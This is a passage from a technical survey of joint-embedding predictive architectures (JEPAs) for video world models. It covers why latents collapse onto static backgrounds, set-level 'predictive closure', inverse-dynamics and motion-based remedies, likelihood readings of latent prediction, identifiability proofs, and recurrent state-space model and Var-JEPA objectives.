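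Putting several frames of the same video into each SIGReg test gives some protection against encoding only the background, because an encoder that does so repeats the same values within a test. On DROID, every run still ended up encoding little besides the background, although larger SIGReg weights delayed this failure from about epoch 7 to epoch 48.

### Judging features one at a time

Researchers have mostly explained these results feature by feature. Sobal and colleagues, and later Karmann and colleagues, describe JEPAs as biased towards slow features. The Enigma Team's 2026 essay describes JEPAs as encoding the most predictable features. In its experiments, a small added pattern filled most of the latent if it stayed the same throughout a sequence, but not if it changed at every observation. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues give a mathematical account for deep linear networks in *How JEPA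 Avoids Noisy Features* (2024).

Slowness and predictability usually go together, but a clock's second hand moves quickly and is easy to predict. Slowness also depends on the time between frames. A cloud that barely moves in a second may cross the sky in an hour, so the representation can keep the same feature at one frame rate and lose it at another.

In the earlier two-channel example, ranking the channels by how well each could be predicted from its own past gave the right answer, because neither affected the other. In most real scenes, some parts do affect others. A traffic light may change unpredictably, but its colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off.

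### Predictive closure

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that JEPA training selects whole sets of features. A *feature* here is any number that is a function of the observation, such as the light's colour, and a latent represents it if some reasonably smooth function recovers its value from the latent. Let S be a set of features, and let Yₜ(S) be their joint values at time t. The regulariser fixes the distribution of the latents, and therefore its entropy, so the latent has room for a fixed amount of information. A set is *feasible* if some encoder can represent it and it has exactly that entropy. The result is that an ideally trained encoder represents the feasible set with the greatest predictive information:

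S* = the feasible S that maximises I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

The name refers to a set that is as nearly as possible closed under prediction, meaning that its current values determine its next values.

The regulariser takes the same value for every encoder whose latents match the required distribution, so these encoders differ only in prediction loss. The proof assumes that the best predictor's errors are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in each of k latent dimensions, which makes the loss kσ². The entropy of the next latent given the current one is then (k/2) log(2πeσ²) plus a constant that depends on numerical precision. Subtracting this from the fixed entropy of the latent gives the mutual information between consecutive latents, which rises as σ² falls. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising that information. Since a latent and the complete set of features it represents determine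 each other, it is also the same as maximising the mutual information between consecutive feature sets.

Two of these assumptions are idealisations. Real training only approximately matches the required distribution, and the errors need not be Gaussian. Without the Gaussian assumption, minimising the loss still maximises a lower bound on the predictive information. (The resemblance to the likelihood comparison in the previous section is no accident, and the next section gives JEPA a probabilistic reading.)

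Levy and colleagues also split the uncertainty that remains after prediction into two parts. Let Xₜ be the full observation. Among feasible sets, the one with the greatest predictive information is the one that minimises

H(Yₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ)

The first term is *aleatoric uncertainty*, the randomness that would remain in the set's next values even given the whole current observation. The second is *predictive leakage*, the information about those next values that is in the observation but not in the set. Adding a random feature increases the first term, but can reduce the second by more if the feature helps predict the rest of the set.

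### The traffic light in numbers

Suppose the light is red or green with equal probability at every step, independently of its past. The cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now and waits if it is red. The cyclist's current behaviour reflects the previous light, so it reveals nothing about the next move. The table gives the quantities in bits. Predictive information is the entropy minus the other two columns.

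| Features in the latent | Entropy | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Light and cyclist | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ranked individually, both features are worthless. Together they give 1 bit, because the current light determines the cyclist's next move.

Whether the latent keeps the light and the cyclist depends on how predictive the other features are. Suppose it has room for 2 bits, and the scene also contains two independent clouds, each in the left or right half of the sky. If each cloud stays on its side with probability 0.85, it has about 0.39 bits of predictive information. The two clouds together have 0.78 bits, less than the light and cyclist, so the latent keeps the light and cyclist. At a probability of 0.95, the clouds have about 1.43 bits, and the latent keeps them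 instead. The choice changes at a probability of about 0.89. Ranking features individually would select the clouds in both cases.

If a background never changes within a video, two bits describing it carry 2 bits of predictive information, the most that any two bits can carry. This explains the result with fixed backgrounds in Sobal and colleagues' videos and the Enigma Team's pattern. It also suggests that extra latent dimensions may not help, because a detailed background contains many fixed features and a larger latent can store more of them. Doubling the latent is a sensible test for an autoencoder that has lost the cars, but it is therefore less reliable for a JEPA.

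### Testing the set-level account

Levy and colleagues trained small JEPAs with only three latent dimensions on synthetic video collages of photographs, and measured what probes could recover on images the encoder had not seen in training.

Their traffic-light experiment put two photographs next to a small light that changed colour at random. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability q the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. Each photograph had a 50% chance of staying whatever the value of q, so q changed only how well the light predicted which photograph would be replaced next. Probes recovered the light's colour more accurately as q rose, although its next colour was always a coin flip. A larger SIGReg weight reduced this effect.

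They then used four photographs in two pairs, A with B and C with D, where each photograph could be copied into its partner's position at the next step. Neither pair affected the other. When the probability that C would be copied into D's position rose from 0.6 to 1, with nothing about A or B changed, the better-represented pair switched from A/B to C/D. This happened in all three training runs at each of three SIGReg weights.

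The last of these tests varied the length of a chain of photographs with an average copying probability of 0.93 and compared it with a pair whose probability was 0.85. The latent represented the chain better than the pair when the chain had two photographs. When the chain had sixteen, the pair was represented better in all three runs at the main setting, because the latent had no room for the whole chain and a fragment of it predicts itself poorly. At the weakest SIGReg setting, this reversal appeared in only one of three runs.

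The set-level account also implies that a designer can influence how well the latent represents one feature by targeting another. Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing only a blurred version of C from the latent. At the largest weight, probes recovered D almost as accurately as C at all five copying probabilities tested. The latent represented A and B less well. The main version of this test used one training run per setting, though the basic pattern held when they changed the SIGReg weight.

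Giving the predictor C as an extra input, with no added loss, had less consistent effects. D became easier to recover when C was copied into D's position with probability 0.75 or more, but harder when the probability was 0.6. A became easier to recover while B mostly became harder, which predictive closure doesn't explain, since under it A and B are useful only as a pair.

These experiments support the direction of each predicted effect, but they give little evidence about its size in a large model trained on natural video, where nobody can list all the features or vary one relationship at a time. The theorem also doesn't determine which features survive when several are equally predictable. In a deterministic game, a predictor with enough history could in principle forecast the ball as accurately as the score, so the loss alone may not explain why the ball disappears. *H-JEPA* makes a similar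 point about its own collapsed runs, where several solutions could reach zero loss and the training process's bias selected the background.

### Making the latent record change

A latent that encodes only the background is identical in neighbouring frames. One remedy is *inverse dynamics*, which trains a small network to predict the agent's action from zₜ and zₜ₊₁ and passes the error back to the encoder. If the two latents are identical, the network can only guess the average action. When the actions have variance 1 and the background doesn't reveal them, its error can't fall below 1, whatever the batch size. One of the *H-JEPA* experiments gives this error a weight of 50, so a completely collapsed latent would add 50 to the loss.

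On DROID, the model could plan only with inverse dynamics. The researchers scored how closely a planned arm movement followed the recorded human demonstration, with 0 for a robot that stays still. Without inverse dynamics, the best SIGReg setting in one set of runs peaked at 8.4% and later fell far below zero. With inverse dynamics, the score was 30.7%. An alternative that needs no action labels directly rewarded change in the latents between frames. It kept the predictor from copying its input, but no run planned clearly better than staying still, probably because such a reward doesn't distinguish the arm's movement from any other change.

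Ivashkov and colleagues used inverse dynamics alone to prevent collapse. In a test with one controlled dot and one random dot, almost all the variance of their 64-dimensional latent lay in two dimensions, which matched the controlled dot's position. In simulated planning tests, their model roughly matched SIGReg on three two-dimensional tasks, and on a three-dimensional task of moving a cube it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for SIGReg. In the DROID comparison, however, models with inverse dynamics but no SIGReg collapsed, and their plans did worse than taking no action. Using both therefore seems safer for varied real video.

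Inverse dynamics rewards the encoder only for information that helps predict the action. In the three-dot test it recovered the controlled dot and lost the stationary one, and in Pong it kept the bats and lost the ball and the score. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder discards what the training actions don't involve, which they consider a feature of the method. The encoder also can't store velocity, because it sees one frame at a time, and it may keep a distractor that happens to correlate with the actions. *CF-JEPA* (2026) tries to reduce the loss of information by using inverse dynamics to split the latent into controllable and uncontrollable parts.

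MotionJEPA doesn't need action labels. It subtracts each frame from the next and passes the difference image through a second encoder, which outputs a latent dₜ. A small network then predicts dₜ from the frame latents zₜ and zₜ₊₁. A fixed background disappears in the subtraction, so encoding it doesn't help with this prediction, and the frame latents have to contain whatever moved. SIGReg on dₜ stops the second encoder from collapsing, and a lighter SIGReg term on zₜ keeps static information in the latent. The second encoder is needed only during training.

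In the Pong test, this kept all three features. Karmann and colleagues also tested planning in four simulated environments. They replaced the plain backgrounds with a wood texture, using a different piece in each video. The table gives average success rates.

| Training method | 25-step plans | 50-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel (SIGReg) | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| SIGReg with frames pooled over time | 41.7% | 31.9% |
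| Inverse dynamics | 77.2% | 59.3% |
| MotionJEPA | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| MotionJEPA and inverse dynamics | 86.4% | 71.6% |

Gao and Xu report that LeWorldModel averaged 85.8% on the original versions of these tasks, so a harmless-looking texture severely degraded its performance. Removing the SIGReg term on zₜ from MotionJEPA cut its 25-step score to 65.4%, which suggests that planning also needs the static information.

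The texture never moved, however, and MotionJEPA rewards any visible change. For the roadside camera, its extra loss would help keep the cars in the latent, but it would also reward keeping the swaying leaves. A related problem may remain even without a static distractor. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, describe a failure they call physical representation laziness, which affects some SIGReg-trained models in fast-changing environments even though their latents have not collapsed.

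### When the unpredictable feature matters

None of these objectives measures whether a feature matters to the user. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, isolated this problem using 12-by-12-pixel images with a predictable moving background and a bright or dark patch in one corner. The patch changed at random and the agent couldn't influence it, but it determined which action would earn a reward. The reward was not part of the image.

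A linear probe recovered the patch from a JEPA's latent with 0.51 accuracy, where chance is 0.50. Giving the predictor the agent's actions made no difference, nor did adding inverse dynamics when the agent acted at random. The latents had not collapsed, and increasing their size from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the accuracy only to 0.56.

Levy and colleagues can explain this too. The patch adds aleatoric uncertainty and doesn't help predict anything else in the images, so including it only makes the set worse. Their traffic light is different because the cyclist visibly responds to it. Even then, the latent is likely to keep the light only if it also has room for the cyclist. A driver's model could still ignore the light's colour, even if the driver needs to know it when no cyclist or car is around.

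To remedy this, Pendharkar added a loss for predicting the reward. The probe's accuracy rose to 1.00, and the latent kept the features that affected the reward and dropped those that didn't, whether or not the agent could control them. With reward labels on only 2% of the recorded steps, accuracy was already 0.77. The environments are tiny and artificial, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does. Reconstruction also kept the patch, with an accuracy of 1.00 and no reward labels, but it kept the irrelevant features too.

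## When latent prediction amounts to fitting a generative model

Mikulasch and Zenke argue that a JEPA often still models the data, even though it assigns no probability to pixels. They show that if an encoder never gives two different observations the same latent, fitting a distribution to the latents also maximises the likelihood of the observations. If real JEPAs met this condition, much of the dispute between reconstruction and latent prediction would be about terminology.

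### Moving the likelihood into latent space

The argument uses the change-of-variables formula from probability theory. Take an encoder f that is invertible on the data, and choose a distribution P for its latents. Together they imply a density for every observation:

log p(x) = log P(f(x)) + log(how much f stretches space around x)

In one dimension the stretch is the absolute slope of f. Stretching also changes entropy. The entropy of the latents, H[f(x)], equals the entropy of the data, H[x], plus the average log stretch. Averaging the formula over the data therefore gives

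average log p(x) = average log P(f(x)) + H[f(x)] − H[x]

The modeller can't change H[x], and the other two terms add up to minus the KL divergence from P to the actual distribution of the latents. Maximising the likelihood therefore means making the latents follow P, which Mikulasch and Zenke call *latent distribution matching*. The first of these two terms is the alignment term, and the second keeps the latents spread out. The encoder only has to be invertible on observations that occur, so it can map a large image to a short latent if real images vary in few enough ways.

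For two consecutive frames, P is a joint distribution over their latents. If P makes the next latent Gaussian, centred on the predictor's output, the alignment term contains the JEPA's squared prediction error, and the penalty on collapsed latents serves as the entropy term.

In the earlier example, an encoder that multiplied the car's sideways distance by w had a prediction loss of 0.0975w². Up to constants, the alignment term is −w²/2 per step if P assumes that prediction errors have variance 0.0975, and the entropy of the next latent given the current one is ln w. Their sum is largest at w = 1. The ln w term accounts for how much the encoder stretches the distance. If the loss omits it, maximum likelihood gives w = 0, and the encoder collapses.

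### Familiar losses as special cases

Nobody can compute the entropy of a high-dimensional latent exactly, so existing methods differ in how they estimate it as well as in the latent model they assume.

| Method | Assumed relation between the two latents | Entropy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | The second is Gaussian around the first | From the covariance matrix, as if the latents were Gaussian |
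| SimCLR | The second is near the first on a sphere | From how close the latents in a batch are to each other |
| BYOL | The second is near the predictor's output on a sphere | From the predictor's own errors |
| JEPA with stop-gradient | The second is Gaussian around the predictor's output | From the predictor's own errors |

The entropy of a Gaussian depends on the log determinant of its covariance matrix, and VICReg's variance and covariance penalties push in the same directions as a simple approximation to this quantity. For two latent dimensions, the approximation is the sum of the log variances minus the squared correlation. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, it gives −0.25, while the exact value is ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29.

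Stop-gradient belongs in the table even though it has no visible entropy term. An accurate predictor's average log error measures how uncertain the next latent is, so it can serve as an entropy estimate. The gradient of this estimate with respect to the target exactly cancels that of the prediction loss, which leaves the stop-gradient loss. The estimate is only as good as the predictor's assumed error distribution. In the car example, the exact entropy would push w outwards with strength 1/w, but stop-gradient implies a push of strength w. At w = 0.5 these are 2 and 0.5, and they agree only at w = 1. Stop-gradient therefore leaves the latent at its current scale, whereas the exact entropy would restore the right one.

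VICReg and SimCLR also include a term that pure distribution matching lacks, the mutual information between the two latents. Mikulasch and Zenke trained versions with and without this term and found no systematic difference across data sets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear-probe accuracy for the VICReg-like model was 74.7% with the term and 75.9% without it, while the SimCLR-like model reached 73.1% with it and 72.1% without. The entropy estimator and the shape of the latent space mattered more.

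*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* gives another derivation of I-JEPA's loss. It starts from a model with a random latent, shrinks the posterior's noise to zero and sets the weight of the KL term to zero. The weight has to go to zero because the KL divergence from a prior of fixed width grows without limit as the posterior narrows. Without the KL term, however, the ELBO no longer justifies the loss. The starting model also predicts latents, not pixels, so the derivation doesn't connect I-JEPA to a likelihood of the data.

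Latent distribution matching lets a JEPA use Bayesian methods. Mikulasch and Zenke trained a deep encoder with a Kalman filter as the predictor, and no decoder, on recordings from 120 neurons in rats running along a track. A small neural network could predict a rat's position from the filter's state with an R² of 0.98, against 0.88 from the raw recordings. The filter also gave an uncertainty for each estimate.

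### What happens when the encoder discards something

The chain rule for KL divergence shows what is missing when the latent doesn't determine the observation. The mismatch between the data and a full generative model splits into two parts:

mismatch in x = mismatch in z + average mismatch in x given z

If the encoder is invertible, the last term is zero. Otherwise, matching the latents does not measure that term, because measuring it requires a distribution over observations given the latent, which is a decoder with a noise model.

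Suppose the leaves in a frame take one of four equally likely patterns and the latent records only the car. The latents can match P perfectly. A generative model must also describe the leaves, and if its noise model spreads the probability evenly over eight patterns, it loses 1 bit per frame. A JEPA's loss doesn't include that bit, so it also can't reveal whether the leaves mattered.

Mikulasch and Zenke measure the lost information by the *folding entropy*, the uncertainty about x that remains once f(x) is known. It is 2 bits for the leaves. An encoder that records the car's distance from the centre of the lane but not the side folds left onto right and loses 1 bit, if both sides are equally likely. Maximising the entropy of the latents discourages folding, because mapping different observations to the same latents makes the latents less spread out, but folding can still occur when the latent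 model is wrong or the entropy estimate is poor. *Ontic state recovery through prediction* (2026) describes the resulting limit geometrically. The size of the set of states that share an encoder output limits how precisely anyone can recover the true state.

This condition conflicts with the usual argument for JEPAs. LeCun recommends them because the encoder can ignore the leaves, but the equivalence holds only if the encoder keeps them. Mikulasch and Zenke accept this and suggest that self-supervised encoders discard little, since the latents often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while researchers typically estimate that photographs vary in only a few tens. On their view, the benefit of working in latent space is control over how the information is arranged, so that a simple readout can find the useful parts.

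Spare dimensions are weak evidence of invertibility, though, because the JEPAs that lost the Pong ball and Pendharkar's patch had plenty of them. Mikulasch and Zenke checked invertibility directly and found a locally invertible encoder, but they used a toy data set with a known generating process. JEPAs can't be doing maximum likelihood on the images in tasks where they lose visible features.

Another of their experiments shows that details of the loss matter when the encoder is not invertible. They trained a model to assign pairs of handwritten digits to ten categories, using an encoder that output probabilities, and it recovered the digit's identity with 0.99 accuracy. Adding the mutual information term, which was harmless in the earlier comparison, made categories collapse. To prevent this, they had to deliberately give the model a wrong assumption about how often the pairs match.

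### Content, style and SimVAE

Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, had already compared the two families through a generative model, focusing on the loss of information. Their *SSL Model* describes a group of related observations, such as distorted copies of one photograph. A variable y determines the content that the copies share. Each copy has its own latent z, drawn from a narrow cluster p(z | y), and its position within the cluster determines its style, such as colour or orientation. A decoder turns each z into an image.

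The ELBO of this model contains the usual reconstruction and encoder entropy terms, plus a term that rewards latents for being probable under their cluster. The cluster term alone would pull all copies of a photograph to a single point. Reconstruction prevents this, because a decoder can't produce both a car and its mirror image from the same latent. Contrastive methods and their relatives keep the cluster term but replace reconstruction with the entropy of all latents together. This entropy keeps different photographs apart but does little to separate copies of the same one, so the latent tends to lose style.

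Pure distribution matching uses the joint entropy of the two latents, which falls without limit as they become identical. VICReg and SimCLR instead use twice the entropy of a single latent, which doesn't penalise identical latents as long as the content alone can fill the latent space. The tests that found no difference between the two versions measured classification accuracy, which depends on content, so they were poorly suited to detecting a loss of style.

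Bizeul and colleagues trained the SSL Model directly, as a VAE called SimVAE, with ten distorted copies per image. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a small neural network probe. CR-VAE is an earlier VAE that also encourages distorted copies to have similar latents.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CelebA (gender) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 97.8 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| CR-VAE | 97.7 | 82.6 | 93.1 | 36.8 |
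| SimVAE | 98.4 | 82.1 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| SimCLR | 97.2 | 74.9 | 93.7 | 67.4 |
| VICReg | 96.7 | 73.2 | 94.7 | 69.7 |

On CIFAR-10, SimVAE cut the gap between the best VAE and the best method without a decoder from about 33 points to about 18, which is still large. Its wins on the two simplest data sets are weaker evidence for the SSL Model, because a plain VAE also beat SimCLR and VICReg there. The style results are more direct evidence for the theory. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, SimVAE improved on the methods without decoders by 14.8% on tasks that need style, such as predicting hair colour. Decoders trained on the frozen SimCLR and VICReg latents reproduced orientation and colour poorly.

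The theory may also explain why many self-supervised methods compute the loss on the output of a few extra layers, called a *projection head*, and then throw those layers away. Bizeul and colleagues conjecture that the earlier layers work better because the loss has collapsed their clusters less, so they keep more style.

### When prediction recovers the true latents

Locatello and colleagues proved that training a generative model on shuffled images can't distinguish the true latents from remixed ones. Several 2026 papers show that predictive models without decoders can do better, under assumptions about how the latents change.

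Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse LeJEPA, which has no predictor and combines SIGReg with a loss that pulls together the encoder's outputs for two related observations. They assume that the true latents are independent standard Gaussians, that each has the same correlation ρ between the two observations, and that the encoder has as many output dimensions as there are true latents. Under these assumptions, if the encoder's outputs are exactly Gaussian and the loss reaches its minimum, the outputs equal the true latents up to a rotation or reflection.

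Any curved function of a Gaussian latent is harder to predict than the latent itself. If the car's sideways distance s has correlation 0.95 between frames, the rescaled square (s² − 1)/√2 has correlation 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and the corresponding cubic feature has about 0.86. For a feature of variance 1, the loss is 2(1 − correlation), so it is 0.10 for s and 0.195 for the square. Any curvature in the encoder therefore raises the loss.

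That argument needs the correlations to be equal. Suppose scene brightness has a correlation of only 0.2 and the latent has two dimensions. Storing s and its rescaled square gives a total correlation of 1.85, while storing s and brightness gives 1.15. The square is uncorrelated with s, so under a penalty on only variances and covariances, the latent would store the square and lose brightness. SIGReg would penalise this pair because the square isn't Gaussian, but the theorem gives no guarantee when the correlations differ.

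Experiments by Klindt and colleagues show the same sensitivity. On artificial data that met the assumptions, linear recovery had an R² above 0.999 with up to 2,048 latents. On images of a simulated two-jointed arm, it reached 0.95 when they sampled the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process. When the images came from an agent performing a task, with uneven and non-Gaussian motion, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5. They also proved that in a world of independent latents with additive noise, only Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. Adding a predictor barely changed recovery in tests with eight latents, but the theorem doesn't cover predictors.

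Mikulasch and Zenke proved a result that does cover them, including nonlinear ones. It allows the latents to have any distribution but requires the prediction errors to be Gaussian with a fixed covariance. A curved remapping of the latents would distort the errors differently in different places, so they would no longer fit a single Gaussian. In their test, the method recovered a dot's position from images with an R² of 0.94. Recovery got worse with more than four latents, and a stop-gradient version recovered the position only approximately. At a fork in the road, the distribution of a car's next position has two separate peaks, which violates the Gaussian assumption, and they did not find the method reliably robust to such cases.

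Some quantities, such as a car's heading, are angles, so 359° and 1° are neighbours. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* that a Gaussian target distorts such latents, while a target with the right shape can recover them. If the heading's cosine and sine have correlation 0.95 between frames, the next simplest features, the cosine and sine of twice the angle, have correlation 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. This gap is wider than in the Gaussian case, which makes the correct solution easier to distinguish from the alternatives. However, the designer has to know the shape in advance.

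Klindt and colleagues proved that recovering the latents up to a rotation is enough for planning when the cost depends only on distances. Adjusting a single latent also requires the right axes, which the latents' distribution doesn't reveal, as in the earlier example of rotated position and brightness. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the pixels to find them. Suppose a car's position affects 10 pixels of a 100-pixel image and brightness affects all 100. The true latents have 110 latent-to-pixel links, while two mixtures of them have 200. Choosing the rotation with the fewest links recovers the individual latents up to order and sign. The method needs no trained decoder and works on a finished model, but it uses information from the observations that the latent objective lacks.

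*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims for a result between recovering the latents up to a rotation and recovering each one individually. It separates the part of the state that stays fixed across matched pairs, such as a cube's position seen from two cameras, from the part that varies. This resembles the division into content and style, but SplitJEPA keeps both parts. Every direction of the varying part must change in at least some of the pairs. If viewpoint and lighting always change together in the same proportion, another combination of the two never changes, and the model can wrongly treat it as fixed content.

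The table lists what each proof requires.

| Result | Assumptions about the world | Requirements on the model | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | Independent Gaussian latents with equal correlations over time | Exactly Gaussian outputs, matching dimension, minimum loss | Rotation or reflection |
| Mikulasch and Zenke | Gaussian prediction errors with fixed covariance | Exact match to the latent model, invertible encoder, predictor that covers the latent space | Affine map |
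| Nicollier and colleagues | Latents on a suitable surface, such as a uniform sphere, diffusing along it | Outputs that match the same distribution on the same surface, minimum loss | Rotations and reflections that preserve the surface |
| Zheng and colleagues | No two latents affect the same set of pixels, and the effects don't cancel out | Latents already recovered up to a rotation, then the sparsest links to the pixels | Order and sign |
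| Hua and colleagues | The Gaussian dynamics of the first row, plus matched pairs that vary in every direction of the changing part | Minimum prediction loss, known block sizes, agreement across pairs | Rotation within each block |

In all five proofs, the observation is a function of the true latents alone, so the leaves must be among the latents and the encoder has to keep them. To test what happens when it can't keep every latent, Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder fewer dimensions than the eight latents in the data. It kept a subset of directions almost intact and lost the rest. Their theory leaves open which directions survive.

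### SIGReg as a free energy

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) connects JEPAs to Bayesian inference without assuming that the encoder is invertible. According to active inference, a theory of perception and action, agents minimise a variational free energy F, which is the negative ELBO with the predictor's distribution as the prior.

The derivation replaces the ELBO's reconstruction term with the mutual information between observation and latent. This is infinite for a deterministic encoder with continuous latents, so the derivation adds a small, fixed amount of hypothetical Gaussian noise to the encoder's output. The mutual information is then the entropy of the latents minus a constant. If SIGReg works perfectly, the latents are exactly isotropic Gaussian and their entropy is a known constant. The KL divergence reduces to the squared prediction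 error plus another constant. The LeJEPA loss therefore equals a modified free energy F⁺, up to constants and scaling.

VICReg does not give such an exact match, because it estimates the entropy as if the latents were Gaussian and can therefore overstate it. Latents spread uniformly over a cube with variance 1 per dimension get the same VICReg score as Gaussian latents with the same variance, but have about 0.18 nats less entropy per dimension.

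The algebra is exact under the stated assumptions, and a proof checker verified its core. The assumptions include unlimited data and perfectly Gaussian latents, although the paper also bounds the error when SIGReg succeeds only approximately. Arnez and Gomez-Villa call the encoder noise an "interpretive device", since working JEPAs don't add it. The paper contains no experiments and leaves testing its predictions, such as more evenly spread latents and better discrimination between nearby goals, to later work.

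The paper's claim that F⁺ can't fall below −log p(x), the surprise of an observation, does not follow from its definitions. F⁺ is F with log p(x) added, so the usual bound on F becomes F⁺ ≥ 0. With exact inference at the fork, the KL penalty for the blurred frame is 0.124 bits, and the frame supplies the same 0.124 bits about the driver's turn. F⁺ is therefore 0, while the frame's surprise is 2.06 bits.

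F⁺ measures how well the latents match the predictor's predictions, given how much information the latents hold, but not how well the model explains the frame. The background-only encoder from Sobal and colleagues' videos can therefore reach the lowest possible F⁺. A generative model of the same videos would lose likelihood on every frame if it didn't capture the dot's position.

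## Building one objective from both

An encoder that stores only the background can satisfy a latent objective because no term in that objective requires the latents to reconstruct the frame. In a Bayesian model of video, the ELBO for a sequence contains both a reconstruction loss and a prediction loss on the latents, so combining the two needs no new theory.

### The ELBO of a recurrent state-space model

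The Dreamer agents learn to act inside rollouts from a world model called a *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM). PlaNet, a 2019 agent that planned from images, introduced this design, according to *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026). An RSSM has four parts. The symbol hₜ now stands for a learned summary of the history instead of the history itself.

- hₜ = r(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) updates the summary from the last latent and the last action.
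- p(zₜ | hₜ) is the prior, which predicts the latent before the new frame arrives.
- q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) is the posterior, which infers the latent using the new frame as well.
- p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) is the decoder.

For given actions, the joint probability of frames and latents is the product of the prior and decoder terms over all time steps. The encoder's distribution is the product of the posteriors. The ELBO is the average logarithm of the first product divided by the second, which splits into a sum over time:

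ELBO = Σₜ E_q[log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + log p(zₜ | hₜ) − log q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)]

= Σₜ E_q[log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − KL(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ))]

The reconstruction term rewards latents that explain the new frame. The KL term penalizes the difference between the state inferred with the frame and the state predicted without it.

The Kalman filter example shows how the two terms conflict. After one reading, the forecast of the car's sideways distance had mean 0.95 and variance 0.549. Suppose the next reading is 2.95, further out than expected, and the sensor noise still has variance 1. The table gives the loss in nats for three possible encoders.

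| Inferred state | Reconstruction loss | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast, ignoring the reading | 3.19 | 0 | 3.19 |
| The exact posterior (mean 1.66, variance 0.354) | 1.93 | 0.50 | 2.43 |
| Almost a copy of the reading (mean 2.95, variance 0.01) | 0.92 | 5.16 | 6.08 |

The exact posterior gives the lowest total, which equals the negative log evidence of the reading. If the reading had matched the forecast, the exact posterior's KL penalty would have been only 0.04.

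If the prior and the posterior are Gaussian with the same fixed variance σ², the KL term equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which is a JEPA's prediction loss up to scale. Minimising this term improves the prior's forecasts and pulls the encoder towards latents that are easy to forecast. By itself it would favour constant latents and static backgrounds, as a JEPA's loss does, but the reconstruction term counters both tendencies.

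Dreamer-type models often also predict the reward and whether the episode continues. In the Bayesian model, these are extra observations, and each adds its own log-likelihood to the sum. A reward term would have kept the bright or dark patch that Pendharkar's JEPA lost.

A planner rolls the model forward many steps without seeing a frame, but this ELBO trains the decoder only on latents from the posterior, and its KL term compares forecasts only one step ahead. The same gap between training and planning appears in hand-assembled losses. The base model in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) has no KL term. Its loss sums a one-step latent prediction loss, a latent loss over a multi-step rollout, and reconstruction losses on the current observation and the decoded one-step prediction. The rollout loss trains the dynamics over several steps,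 but the decoder never receives a latent more than one step away from an observation.

### Var-JEPA

Dreamer began as a generative model, and its KL term happens to resemble a JEPA. Gögl and Yau worked in the other direction. They asked which generative model would have a JEPA's encoders as its approximate posteriors, and arrived at a model of two observations, a context x and a target y, with three latents. The context latent s_x and the target latent s_y belong to the two observations, and an auxiliary latent z stands for whatever affects the target but is missing from the context. Their model generates a pair of observations as follows:

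1. Draw s_x and z independently from standard Gaussians.
2. Decode x from s_x.
3. Draw s_y from a Gaussian whose mean and covariance a network computes from s_x and z.
4. Decode y from s_y.

The joint distribution is therefore

p(x, y, s_x, z, s_y) = p(s_x) p(z) p(x | s_x) p(s_y | s_x, z) p(y | s_y).

The network in step 3 is the JEPA predictor. In this model it is a *conditional prior*, a distribution over the target latent given the context, which plays the same part as the RSSM's p(zₜ | hₜ). The encoders supply the approximate posterior q(s_x | x) q(z | s_x) q(s_y | s_x, z, y). Taking the average log of the joint distribution over this posterior, and grouping each latent's prior with its posterior, leaves five terms. Written as losses, they are:

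| Loss term | What it does |
|---|---|
| −E_q[log p(x \| s_x)] | Makes the context latent explain the context |
| −E_q[log p(y \| s_y)] | Makes the target latent explain the target |
| KL(q(s_x \| x) ‖ p(s_x)) | Limits the information in the context latent |
| E_q[KL(q(z \| s_x) ‖ p(z))] | Limits the information in the auxiliary latent |
| E_q[KL(q(s_y \| s_x, z, y) ‖ p(s_y \| s_x, z))] | Brings the predicted and inferred target latents together |

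The last loss contains the JEPA's prediction error and an entropy term that stops the inferred target latent from shrinking to a point. If both encoders return constants, all three KL losses can be zero, but the two reconstruction losses stay high. This is why the model should avoid collapse without SIGReg or a slow copy of the encoder, but the argument depends on the noise model. Gögl and Yau allow the decoders' noise variance to be learned or fixed at 1. The linear analysis by Lucas and colleagues showed that fixed noise can leave a latent dimension with no information about the data when the data vary less than the noise does.

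Gögl and Yau infer the auxiliary latent z from the context alone, so that information about the target can't leak through it. But this makes z less useful. At the fork, the z drawn in training is unrelated to the turn the driver then takes, so the predictor can't learn that one value means left and another right. A model that ignored z could reach the same ELBO. If the car ends up at −1 or +1 with equal probability, the best single Gaussian has mean 0, which puts its peak between the roads.

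#### What the decoders contribute

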